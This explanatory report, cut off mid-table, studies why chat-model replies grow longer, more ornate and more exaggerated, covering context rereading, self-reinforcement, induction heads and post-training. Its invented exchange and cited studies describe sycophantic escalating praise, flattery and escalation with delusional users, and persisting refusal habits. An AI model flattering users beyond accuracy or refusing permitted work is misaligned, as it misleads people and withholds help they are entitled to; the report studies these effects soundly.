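# Stylistic drift in long language-model conversations: why replies grow longer, more ornate and more exaggerated

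## How a chat model rereads its own replies, and what counts as drift

Stylistic drift is a change in how a language model writes during one conversation, when nobody has asked for the change. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude let people chat with such a program. The typical complaint is that replies become longer, more ornate and more exaggerated as the conversation goes on. How often and how strongly this happens has to be measured, and any measurement needs to define "drift" first, because researchers use the word for several different things.

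### One token at a time, from the whole transcript

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The software repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

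*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of an output $y$ at turn $t$ as $q_t(y) = P_\theta(y \mid x_{<t})$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and $x_{<t}$ is everything in the conversation before that turn. A turn is one message from either side. The parameters stay fixed during a conversation, so if a model's twentieth reply differs in style from its first, the difference must come from the conversation, from chance, or from the provider swapping the model partway through.

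Most of that conversation is usually the model's own prose. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for developers who build on Claude, explains that the service is stateless by default. It keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's program sends the full history each time. In the guide's example, the greeting "Hello, Claude" is 12 tokens of input. The next request contains that greeting, the model's "Hello!" and a new question, 30 tokens in all. The model's answer is 309 tokens, so a further request would contain about 340 tokens before the user's new message was added.

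OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same loop. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, so the developer sends only the new message, but the model still has to process all the earlier tokens, which count as input.

If a user writes 20 words at a time and the model answers in 300, the model's replies make up about 94% of the transcript. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can also write earlier "assistant" messages themselves, and the model continues from those too. An experimenter can therefore insert an ornate reply early in a conversation and observe the replies that follow.

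A model can reread only what fits in its context window, the text it can draw on when it writes its next words. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window holds up to a million tokens in the company's recent models and 200,000 in others. A million tokens is room for roughly 3,000 replies of the length in the example above, so an ordinary chat fits in full. When a chat outgrows the window, the application can drop the oldest messages first, which removes the replies written before the style drifted. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an alternative in which the model summarises the conversation as it nears a set limit, so later replies build on a summary the model wrote. By default, many recent Claude models also keep in context the reasoning they wrote out before each earlier answer, while older ones discard it.

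### An invented exchange

In a made-up exchange, a user pastes in a paragraph about an old garden shed and asks for comments. The reply opens with "This is a really nice start" and then gives some useful suggestions. Nothing in the request called for enthusiasm, but the phrase is mild and easy to overlook.

The writer revises the paragraph and pastes in the new version without comment. The input now contains the first paragraph, the first reply with its "really nice", and the revision. The model is now more likely to open with praise, because the transcript already contains one such opening and a pattern becomes more probable each time it appears in the context. This effect is called self-reinforcement. The second reply opens, "This is a truly lovely revision, thoughtful and charming!"

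When the writer pastes in a third version, the input already contains two openings that praise the piece, the second more strongly than the first. The text about the shed has not changed much, but the third reply begins, "This is an absolutely stunning piece of writing, a lantern in the fog, and easily your best yet!"

Rereading helps explain why a phrase persists from one reply to the next, but not why it becomes more exaggerated. A model that merely copied would have written "a really nice start" three times. The change from "really nice" to "absolutely stunning" needs another cause, perhaps a preference for emphasis left over from training, or sycophancy, the tendency to praise and agree with the user beyond what accuracy supports. The model then rereads the stronger wording, and its next reply starts from there.

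### Where the usual style comes from

A model that has only learned to predict text may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers. Developers show it examples of good replies and then collect preference data. *ConvoDrift* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard unit of this data as a prompt with two candidate replies and a judgement of which is better. The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and they adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher.

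Kotalawala and colleagues object that this usually combines many people's tastes into a single reward signal. They had the same pairs of replies judged from five standpoints, including a "task-first" reader who wants minimal elaboration and an "expressive and energetic" one who wants vivid language. A single score cannot reflect both preferences, so the assistant ends up with a default style that suits the average judgement.

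*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models on five kinds of text. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that uses example requests and answers. None of the models reproduced the human distribution of linguistic features, even when given up to three human examples. The paper also cites earlier work in which a version of Meta's Llama without instruction tuning came much closer to human writing. This is fairly good evidence that post-training shapes how a model normally writes, but it doesn't show whether the writing changes during a conversation.

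### Counting wordiness, ornament and exaggeration

"Verbose", "florid" and "hyperbolic" are matters of opinion until somebody ties them to things that can be counted.

For verbosity the obvious count is words per reply.

Florid prose is rich in adjectives and figurative language. The share of a text's tokens that are adjectives is a standard measure of how descriptive it is, and *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) lists it among the features that best separate model-written from human persuasion. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) classifies the faults that writers correct in AI text, and one of its categories is "purple prose", writing so elaborate that its style distracts from the story. Software tags adjectives reliably, but identifying metaphors takes judgment. Researchers increasingly leave such judgments to another model, whose errors then carry over into the counts.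 In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted the repetitive rhetorical devices.

Hyperbolic prose relies on intensifiers ("really", "absolutely"), superlatives, exclamation marks and emoji. The persuasion study just mentioned counted boosters (words such as "clearly" that raise the certainty of a claim) and maximizers (such as "completely") per 100 words. It also counted hedges such as "perhaps", which the human persuaders used roughly 40% more often than the models did. Prose can therefore become more emphatic by losing hedges, even if it gains no intensifiers.

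Applied to the opening sentences of the three invented replies, the counts come out as follows.

| Opening sentence | Words | Adjectives | Figures of speech | Intensifiers | Superlatives | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second reply | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third reply | 18 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The values in most columns rise, but the share of adjectives rises from 17% to 33% and then falls to 11%, because the ornament in the third sentence is a metaphor made of nouns. Researchers who tracked only adjectives would conclude that the prose had become plainer.

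Chance is another problem, because a model gives two different answers when asked the same thing twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much apparent change is only noise. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures the distance between model and human text in units of the ordinary variation between two consecutive passages of human writing. A similar test for drift would be to generate the first reply many times and check whether the conversation's twentieth reply falls outside that spread.

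The topic of a conversation can also change. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) measured vocabulary diversity and word overlap from turn to turn in conversations between models, and found that the conversations kept moving away from their starting topic. A chat that moves from tax forms to poetry will use more adjectives by the end, even if the model's style has not changed.

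### Baseline style, drift and new releases

A reply that seems gushing may reflect the model's baseline style, which is how it writes in its first reply, before the conversation has influenced it. It may also reflect drift, which is a change in style caused by the conversation. Or the provider may have changed the model since the user last used it.

Much of the evidence on ornate machine prose concerns models' baseline style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models raised the use of adjectives by 57 to 90% when they edited human drafts. That is a large effect, but a model that writes this way throughout a conversation is not drifting.

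Change between releases is well documented too. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, called it "drift". They found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Style also changes between releases. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, had models write opening paragraphs for news stories. The average sentence grew from 18–20 tokens in models from 2023 to 22–29 in newer ones, and the wording became less varied. The older models had no instruction tuning and the newer ones did, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of time from that of post-training.

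Providers often make such changes without changing the model's name. In March 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o with, among other things, "Fewer emojis", and Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the release notes amounted to a single tweet. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 2026 list a January revision of GPT-5.2 Instant's personality, made through the system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation), a March cut in teaser phrases, and a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant for "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". These are OpenAI's own descriptions, not measurements. If they are accurate, releases can make a model plainer while long conversations make it more ornate, and a study that pooled the two effects might find no change.

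Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, show how misleading the pooling can be. They ran conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and ChatGPT replied 20 times, and graded each reply for behaviours such as flattery, escalation and pushing back. In mid-August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In early October, under the same model name, the ratio was roughly reversed. Someone who tested short conversations in August and long ones in October would have concluded that length improves behaviour.

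Averages over a whole conversation also hide drift. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help at very similar overall rates, but GPT-4o did so most often around its fourth reply and less and less after that, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often towards the end. The study measured referrals rather than style, but a mean word count would hide changes in reply length in the same way.

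A simple way to check for drift is to put the latest question, with whatever text it needs, into a new conversation. If the answer is just as florid, the cause is the model's baseline style or a new release, not the length of the conversation. The check works only if nothing carries over from earlier chats. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji that apply across chats, and Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next. An old conversation may also contain replies from more than one model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing chats continued automatically on newer models. The prose in such a transcript can change partway through because a different model has taken over, and that model reads the earlier replies as if they were its own.

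### When the user asked for the change

In this report, stylistic drift means a change in style that the user did not request. If a user picks a friendlier personality from a menu or writes "make it more fun", the resulting change in tone is not drift. Published datasets do not always use the word this way. Kotalawala and colleagues built ConvoDrift, a dataset of 15,727 model-written conversations of six exchanges each. It labels an exchange "drift" only when the user requests a new style, which is the opposite of the meaning here. Dongre and colleagues use "context drift" to mean a gradual departure from the user's original goal. In one of their tests, a model first receives instructions to write formally, in three bullet points, and then receives requests to be more conversational. If it complies, they count the result as movement away from the goal. ConvoDrift would also label this change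 "drift", but it is not stylistic drift because the user asked for it.

An example conversation from Kotalawala and colleagues shows how the two kinds of change can occur together. The user asks for a tweet about recovery, and the model's first version says that recovery "isn't the finish line" and ends with two hashtags. When the user asks for a more formal tone, the model drops both the image and the hashtags. The user then asks only for something shorter and more direct, and the model brings back the finish line image and the same two hashtags. The dataset labels that last exchange as free of drift because the user had not requested a new tone. But the model dropped the formal register without being asked, and the new version opens with the same few words as its first reply, though most of the wording between the opening and the hashtags is new.

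## What has been measured in long conversations

Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks the style of a model's replies, turn by turn, across a large set of ordinary chats. Researchers have mostly measured whether answers stay correct and how long they get. The remaining evidence consists of complaints from users and remarks by companies about their own products.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

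Laban and Hayashi (2025) came closest to a controlled experiment in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into "shards", short statements that together carry the same information. One maths problem is to work out how long Jay needs to reach 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages.

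A second model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It selected which shard to reveal next and reworded it to fit the conversation. The model under test received no notice that the task would arrive in pieces. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or no shards were left. Laban and Hayashi ran this simulation on 15 models, ten times per instruction. They also gave the models the original instruction whole and the shards as a single list, for more than 200,000 conversations in total.

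Models scored on average 39% lower when the task was split across several messages. When all the pieces were in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, $A = P_{90}$, and its unreliability as the gap between that score and its 10th-percentile score, $U = P_{90} - P_{10}$. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled. The same model might succeed at a task in one conversation and fail badly at it in the next, which is a reason to be careful about judging a model from a single long chat.

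Laban and Hayashi also measured answer length on four tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, captioning tables and summarizing documents. On all but the captions, a model's first attempt was about as long as its answer when given the whole instruction at once. Later attempts got longer, and the final ones were 20 to 300% longer than the single-message answers. They call this "answer bloat" and attribute it to the model's reliance on its own earlier attempts. A model that has guessed at an unstated requirement tends to keep the guess in its next version, even after the user has stated the actual requirement, so outdated guesses accumulate in the answer.

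This is probably the best published evidence that replies grow longer, but the experimenters measured only the answer extracted from each reply (a function, query, caption or summary), without the explanations and follow-up questions that models put around it. The rise from attempt to attempt also partly reflects selection. In the code and database tasks, a conversation stopped at the first correct answer, so fifth attempts come only from conversations in which the first four failed, and those probably involved harder problems with longer solutions.

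Comparing only fully correct answers avoids most of that difficulty. Correct programs averaged 850 characters when the task came in pieces and 668 when it came whole, making them 27% longer. Correct database queries averaged 129 characters against 113. The models solved fewer problems when the task came in pieces and presumably failed the hard ones first, so the remaining solutions should, if anything, have been shorter.

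Runs with longer replies also tended to score lower. For each model and instruction, Laban and Hayashi sorted the ten piecemeal runs by average reply length, this time counting the whole reply. On five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50% higher than those with the longest.

| Task | Score, shortest fifth | Score, longest fifth | Shortest relative to longest |
|---|---|---|---|
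| Python functions | 55.3 | 42.5 | +30% |
| Maths problems | 62.9 | 56.1 | +12% |
| Database queries | 43.8 | 31.3 | +40% |
| Table captions | 25.0 | 21.8 | +15% |
| Summaries | 15.4 | 10.3 | +50% |
| Commands to other software | 41.5 | 50.8 | −18% |

These are relative differences, and the 50% for summaries is a gap of only five points. Laban and Hayashi suspect that long replies do harm because they contain more assumptions, which confuse the model later on. Failure could also cause long replies. If answers get longer with each failed attempt, a conversation that goes badly will have a higher average reply length. Or short replies may be a sign that the model is asking questions instead of guessing. In the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model made its first attempt at an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited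 until the last fifth.

Laban and Hayashi tested two remedies on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using four of the tasks. In "recap", the user ends the conversation with a message that restates every shard. In "snowball", each new message repeats all the earlier shards. GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the whole instruction, 59.1 with the shards alone, 76.6 with recap and 65.3 with snowball. The corresponding scores for GPT-4o-mini were 86.8, 50.4, 66.5 and 61.8. Recap recovered about half of the loss. Laban and Hayashi put the benefit of snowball at 15 to 20%, but by their scores it recovered 18% of the loss for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. They add that recap is unrealistic, since nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

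GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the list of shards was the first thing it read and 76.6 when a recap gave it the same list at the end of a conversation. The obvious difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts. These scores measure correctness, so they don't show whether either remedy kept the answers short.

Conversation length itself probably caused none of this. In a side experiment, Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Performance dropped with just two pieces, and splitting further made little difference. They also had the two GPT-4o models translate a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and found no loss in performance. The drop seems to come from revising an answer as new requirements arrive, whereas the drift that users describe gets worse as the chat goes on. The experiment also left out creative writing, where one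 would expect ornate prose to show up most.

*Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) calls the evidence on conversation length "scant" and criticises an earlier study for using only six-turn conversations without comparing different lengths. It varied the length and found effects that depended on it, but it measured whether models answered factual yes-or-no questions correctly, so it provides no evidence about style.

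Newer models may also lose less accuracy when a question arrives in pieces. The models Laban and Hayashi tested date from spring 2025 or earlier. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to questions about images. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 69.3% when it got the whole question at once to 65.4% when the question came in pieces, while that of a small older model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fell from 40.8% to 14.2%.

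Both studies used simulated users for at least part of their work, and simulated users can behave very differently from people. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared simulated users with real customers of a customer-service system. The median message was 19 words long from real customers and 111 from simulated ones. Real conversations had a median of three customer messages and simulated ones six, with a quarter of the simulated chats stopping at the cap of eight. This was only one simulator in one setting, but if a model matches its replies to the length of the user's messages, a simulation like this would make it look wordier than it is with real customers. Laban and Hayashi's simulated user was artificial in a different way, since it supplied at most one new fact per message, and they say that its conversations don't represent natural ones.

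### Reply length in real chats

Logs of real use would avoid this problem. The two best-known public collections are WildChat, which contains conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million with a range of models. Nobody seems to have published measurements of reply length or style by turn for either. The closest is a graph in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) that shows how much text has built up in the context by each round of a WildChat conversation, but that total would rise even if every reply were the same length.

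Most logged conversations are too short to show much drift. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) reports that over 60% of WildChat conversations and 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations consist of one question and one answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts somewhat differently and gives WildChat a median of two question-and-answer pairs and a mean of 3.3. In ShareChat, which covers several chatbots, the Gemini conversations have a median of three pairs but a mean of 11.2. A few very long chats must be raising that mean, and they are the ones to study if drift needs a long conversation.

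Jin and colleagues collected their own set of longer conversations, the only set found for this report with a usable series of reply lengths. They recruited 1,058 people, gave each person one of 20 models without saying which, and asked them to work on two everyday tasks of their choice. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The median conversation had eight turns, four of which were the model's replies.

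The replies did not get longer. Their average length varied between about 480 and 810 tokens across positions, and was near the bottom of that range at turn 20, the model's tenth reply. Lengths at every position varied far more than these averages did, from almost zero to well over 2,000 tokens, so Jin and colleagues warn against reading the slight fall as a trend.

This counts against any large and general growth in length over the first ten replies. It is weaker evidence about individual models, because the average pools 20 of them, and growth in one model's replies could offset shrinkage in another's. Participants also had only ten minutes per task, so the data don't cover longer sessions, such as an afternoon of work on one document. Jin and colleagues didn't publish counts of adjectives, intensifiers or metaphors by turn, so their results don't show whether replies became more florid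 without getting longer.

One exception is *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that listen and speak, which found that later replies contained more tokens and proportionally less new information. This is close to what people usually mean by "wordier". But the test covered only three exchanges, and people may well want different things from speech than from text.

### Why later replies can differ without any drift

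Average reply length can rise between the first reply and the tenth even if replies don't get longer within any conversation, because the users who stay differ from those who leave. Suppose that 80 out of 100 users want a quick fact, get a 100-word reply and leave. The other 20 are planning a project and stay for ten replies of 400 words each. The average first reply is then 160 words long, and the average tenth reply is 400.

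Users who stay in a conversation longer give more praise, complaints and corrections than those who leave early, and any of these might change how the model writes. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found that conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M average two turns, while those in which the user comments on a reply average 5.5. Part of that gap exists because a user can only comment after the model has replied.

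The requests change too. Of the user messages that Jin and colleagues collected, 57% extended or deepened an earlier task, and this became more common as conversations went on. Apart from opening requests, only 12.5% started something completely new. Someone who first asks for an outline of a trip and then for a day-by-day plan with prices should get a longer second answer. Requests can also shrink, for example when the user only wants to check one detail, and the shorter replies they call for would hide a tendency to ramble.

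Researchers can avoid the first problem by following the same conversations from beginning to end and comparing each later reply with the first reply in that conversation. To avoid the second, they need to hold the request constant, for example by asking the model the same question with and without the preceding conversation. No one seems to have used either method to measure style in a large sample of real chats.

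The ConvoDrift dataset follows each conversation from start to finish and holds the subject steady, but Kotalawala and colleagues built it for a different purpose, and it can't show how often style changes when nobody asks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the replies, and a filter kept only conversations with several requests for a change of style, so the filter determines the rate of style change in the data. Three human annotators agreed closely when they rated the labels and text quality of a sample, but their agreement doesn't show that the conversations are typical of real use.

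The labels also miss much of what people mean by florid, because they record only whether a reply moved towards a casual and expressive tone, towards a formal and precise one, or neither. In the example about recovery, the user asks for a nature metaphor, and the model compares recovery to a tree growing through the seasons. The dataset marks the request as drift and the reply as no stylistic change, although the prose has become more figurative.

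### What users and companies report

In an undated post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3.1 Pro generates excessive filler language*, a user who was writing solutions to university exercises with the model complains that its prose fills up with adverbs as the conversation grows. The user says that short conversations produce cleaner text and long ones "reliably fall apart", and reports that the word "natively" appeared more than 20 times where it meant nothing.

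In one quoted example, the user would have preferred "the algorithm terminates when the goal state is selected for expansion", which has 11 words. Gemini used 28 words, nine of them adverbs ending in "-ly", and began by writing that the algorithm "definitively conclusively terminates unconditionally precisely exactly". The only information its version adds is that the state comes from a priority queue.

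The post shows that the model can write this way, but not why. The plain versions are the user's own rewrites, so there is no early reply to compare with a late one. The user had also asked for "thorough" solutions and says the model does this every time that word is used, which would make the request at least part of the cause. Another person in the thread suggests asking for the specific things wanted instead. Others say that Gemini is wordy in general, which would make this its usual style rather than drift.

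A post on OpenAI's forum, *Personality drift even with multiple memories and instructions*, says that GPT-4o "reverts back into flowery and overly expressive responses" after being told to be objective. Other users asked for the prompts and the length of the conversation, but the thread gives neither. If the description is right, the model stops following the instruction and returns to its usual style, rather than becoming steadily more ornate.

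Complaints like these can help decide what to test, but they don't show how common the problem is. People rarely post to say that a chat stayed readable, and many who are annoyed don't say so. One participant in Jin and colleagues' study, who was asking how to learn an instrument, noted privately that the answers had too many bullet points and that a few paragraphs might work better. Their next message to the model didn't mention formatting.

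In February 2023, about a week after opening a chat version of Bing to testers, Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or lead it into a tone the company had not intended. It added that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions. A few days later, it limited each chat to five exchanges because of these problems. Microsoft gave no measurements of tone, and the chatbot used a much older model than today's.

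### A model with the opposite habit

Not every model tends towards long and ornate replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's usual writing as dense and technical. In programming work, it sometimes fell into a "dense, terse style" that assumed the reader already knew the context, and its notes in code could be hard for others to follow. Some staff liked this style, while others found it hard to understand. The model also tended to end conversations sooner than users expected, even when the subject seemed agreeable.

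Anthropic had the model summarise staff discussions about its behaviour. In one summary, the model wrote that it can usually fix its dense style on request, "but the default keeps snapping back". The complaint about GPT-4o is similar, except that GPT-4o is said to return to flowery prose and this model to terse prose. If both accounts are accurate, the direction of drift depends on a model's baseline style, and a terse model's replies could well get shorter over a long conversation.

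Anthropic says these observations are illustrative and may not hold in other settings. They mostly concern the model's baseline style, and the card doesn't report reply length by turn. The terse baseline shows that a capable model doesn't have to be wordy, but a terse model can still get wordier as a conversation continues.

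## How a model copies the patterns already in its context

The simplest explanation for stylistic drift is self-reinforcement, in which a model copies patterns it has already written. Researchers have mostly studied this using exact repeats because they are easy to count.

### One sentence, up to a hundred times

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, investigated why models of the time got stuck writing the same sentence over and over. They took a sentence such as "I love oranges", pasted it into the context several times, and checked how probable the model found each word of the next copy. For a sentence of $L$ tokens with $n$ earlier occurrences, they defined the average token probability as

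$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} P_\theta(x_{n,l} \mid s^0, \dots, s^{n-1}, x_{n,1}, \dots, x_{n,l-1})$$

Here $x_{n,l}$ is the $l$-th token of the current copy and $s^0, \dots, s^{n-1}$ are the copies before it. $\mathrm{TP}_0$ is the sentence's average token probability before any repetition. For example, a three-token sentence whose tokens have probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 has a $\mathrm{TP}$ of 0.3.

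Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With more copies, the average probability rose almost without interruption and then levelled off. Real sentences, which were more probable to begin with, rose faster than random strings and came close to their maximum after only a few copies.

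A model usually assigns fairly high probability to its own sentences, so they should reinforce themselves more strongly than most text that a user pastes in. But this result comes from an old model that had 750 million parameters, was trained on only about 100 million words of Wikipedia, and was never trained to hold a conversation.

### One shared word is enough

A year later, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the same effect in models of up to 65 billion parameters. When they repeated "Answer is A" to a version of Meta's LLaMA, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The probability of repeated strings of random tokens also came close to 1, which it hadn't done in the earlier experiment. Yan and colleagues think larger models and more training text may explain the difference. If so, a sentence's initial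 probability may matter less in large models than it did in that experiment.

Chatbots rarely repeat a whole sentence word for word, so another of their experiments is more relevant to style. They kept a few tokens of each sentence fixed and replaced the others with random ones, producing sequences such as "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". One fixed token was enough to start the effect. With two, the first made the second more probable each time the pair recurred. After several repeats, the second token's probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 if any number of other tokens separated them. The effect was stronger in larger models, especially for separated tokens.

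Many mannerisms have this form. The frame of "What a truly lovely revision!" can stay the same while the adjective and the noun change, so it could recur even after the conversation changes topic. In ordinary prose, though, many other cues also affect the next word, so any one frame probably has a weaker effect than in these artificial strings.

Yan and colleagues trace a model's self-reinforcing repetition to its training data. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. For example, an article that has mentioned a crater five times will probably mention it again. People often put a few worked examples in a prompt so that the model follows their format, which is called in-context learning, and Yan and colleagues found that self-reinforcement helps the model do this. A repetition penalty, which lowers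 the probability of words already used, can therefore suppress wanted repeats along with unwanted ones.

### Induction heads, and a second route to repetition

Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the latest word and makes the word that followed it more probable now. If "truly lovely" appeared earlier and the latest word is "truly", the head makes "lovely" more probable. This doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it would also work on random strings.

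Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cite Olsson and colleagues' work on heads that match patterns in this way, and ask whether all repetition depends on the same heads. They tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of small research models. They first gave it the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences and had it always choose the most likely next token. It fell into a loop 82% of the time. They then pasted each looping passage twice into a new prompt, which made the model produce the same loop by copying.

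The model produced the same output in both kinds of loop, but by different means. In the spontaneous loops, its confidence was high from the start, and many attention heads each contributed a little. In the copied loops, its confidence started low and rose steeply around the second repeat, and most heads contributed almost nothing. Two heads were active in both settings, but in the spontaneous loops they peaked only after the passage had appeared about twice. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a loop can begin for some other reason, and that copying starts to contribute once there is a passage to copy.

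When the software chose tokens more randomly, copied loops tended to keep the same wording if the prompt already contained several repeats, while the wording of spontaneous loops varied more.

A mannerism in a chat could develop in a similar way. A model might use a phrase in its first two replies because of its training, then keep using it partly because the phrase is now in the transcript. This extrapolates from small models without any chat training. Mahaut and Franzon also measured how much each head favoured the repeated text, which doesn't establish whether the heads they found are induction heads.

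### Do recent chat models still do it?

Some models strongly copy the replies already in their context. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, drew 50 replies to the same question from each of three commercial models and picked one at random. They then wrote a false history in which the user had asked the question several times and the model had given that reply each time. Finally, they asked the question once more and drew another 50 replies. The table shows the average number of different replies out of 50, across 95 questions from real users.

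| Model | No history | Two copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 46 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 39 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 8 |

Gemini gave 50 replies when asked whether people would buy a pill that promised a flat stomach in three days, and 44 of them were identical.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed, so the strength of the effect depends a lot on the model. The count may understate the effect, because two replies that differ by a comma count as different. But a user who asks the same question six times without comment is behaving oddly, and repeating the answer is a reasonable response. In a real chat the questions vary, so there is less to copy exactly.

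Nam and colleagues also found that a wrong answer has more influence the more often it appears. On multiple-choice tests, the accuracy of three small open models fell by 10 to 42% after one wrong answer in the history and by 24 to 62% after five. The wrong answers were picked at random from the options, so a model can repeat an answer it didn't favour beforehand.

Replies attributed to a model can even influence it more than the user's messages do. Given 56 controversial claims, the three commercial models normally departed from their usual position in fewer than 5% of replies. That rose to 18% when the user had argued the other side, and to 28% when the history showed the model itself arguing it. On programming problems, however, one wrong suggestion from the user did more damage than five wrong replies attributed to the model.

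### Picking up a habit without copying the words

Ornate sentences can share almost no words, so copying can explain much of the drift only if models copy something more general than wording. Two studies of other behaviour suggest that they might.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes didn't automatically make later answers wrong.

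The models made more new mistakes when the history contained more of them. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and relate it to in-context learning, because in both cases the model produces a likely continuation of what it has read.

The wrong totals were different numbers, so copying a particular wrong answer can't explain the result. The models may have picked up the transcript's general tendency towards wrong answers, much as they might pick up a tendency towards florid prose. But a history full of mistakes is also a poor set of worked examples, and it may simply have made the task harder to infer. The difficulty of the task also seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could still keep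 a counter that only goes up by one in conditions where they failed to keep this running total.

Qwen3 models that reason before they answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be because reinforcement learning trained the models to get the answer right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way, and because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history. The models' new reasoning also didn't refer back to the old totals.

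Reasoning probably wouldn't protect a model's style in the same way. A model can work out a sum from scratch, but an ordinary request gives it little reason to check whether its opening line is too flowery. In the experiment by Nam and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before replying, and it converged on a single wording more than either of the other models.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied three habits: refusing a request, giving a false answer and sycophancy. They ran conversations of 20 messages, half of them the model's, and recorded whether each reply showed the habit. They then estimated the probability that a reply shows the habit if the previous reply did, and the probability that it doesn't if the previous reply didn't. If the previous reply has no influence, the habit appears with the same probability $p$ either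 way, and the two probabilities add up to $p + (1 - p) = 1$. A sum above 1 means that replies tend to resemble the one before.

| Habit (two sets of questions each) | Average of three open models | One model, same question |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57 and 1.59 | 1.17 and 1.05 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 and 1.14 | 1.20 and 1.13 |
| False answers | 1.13 and 1.12 | 1.03 and 1.03 |

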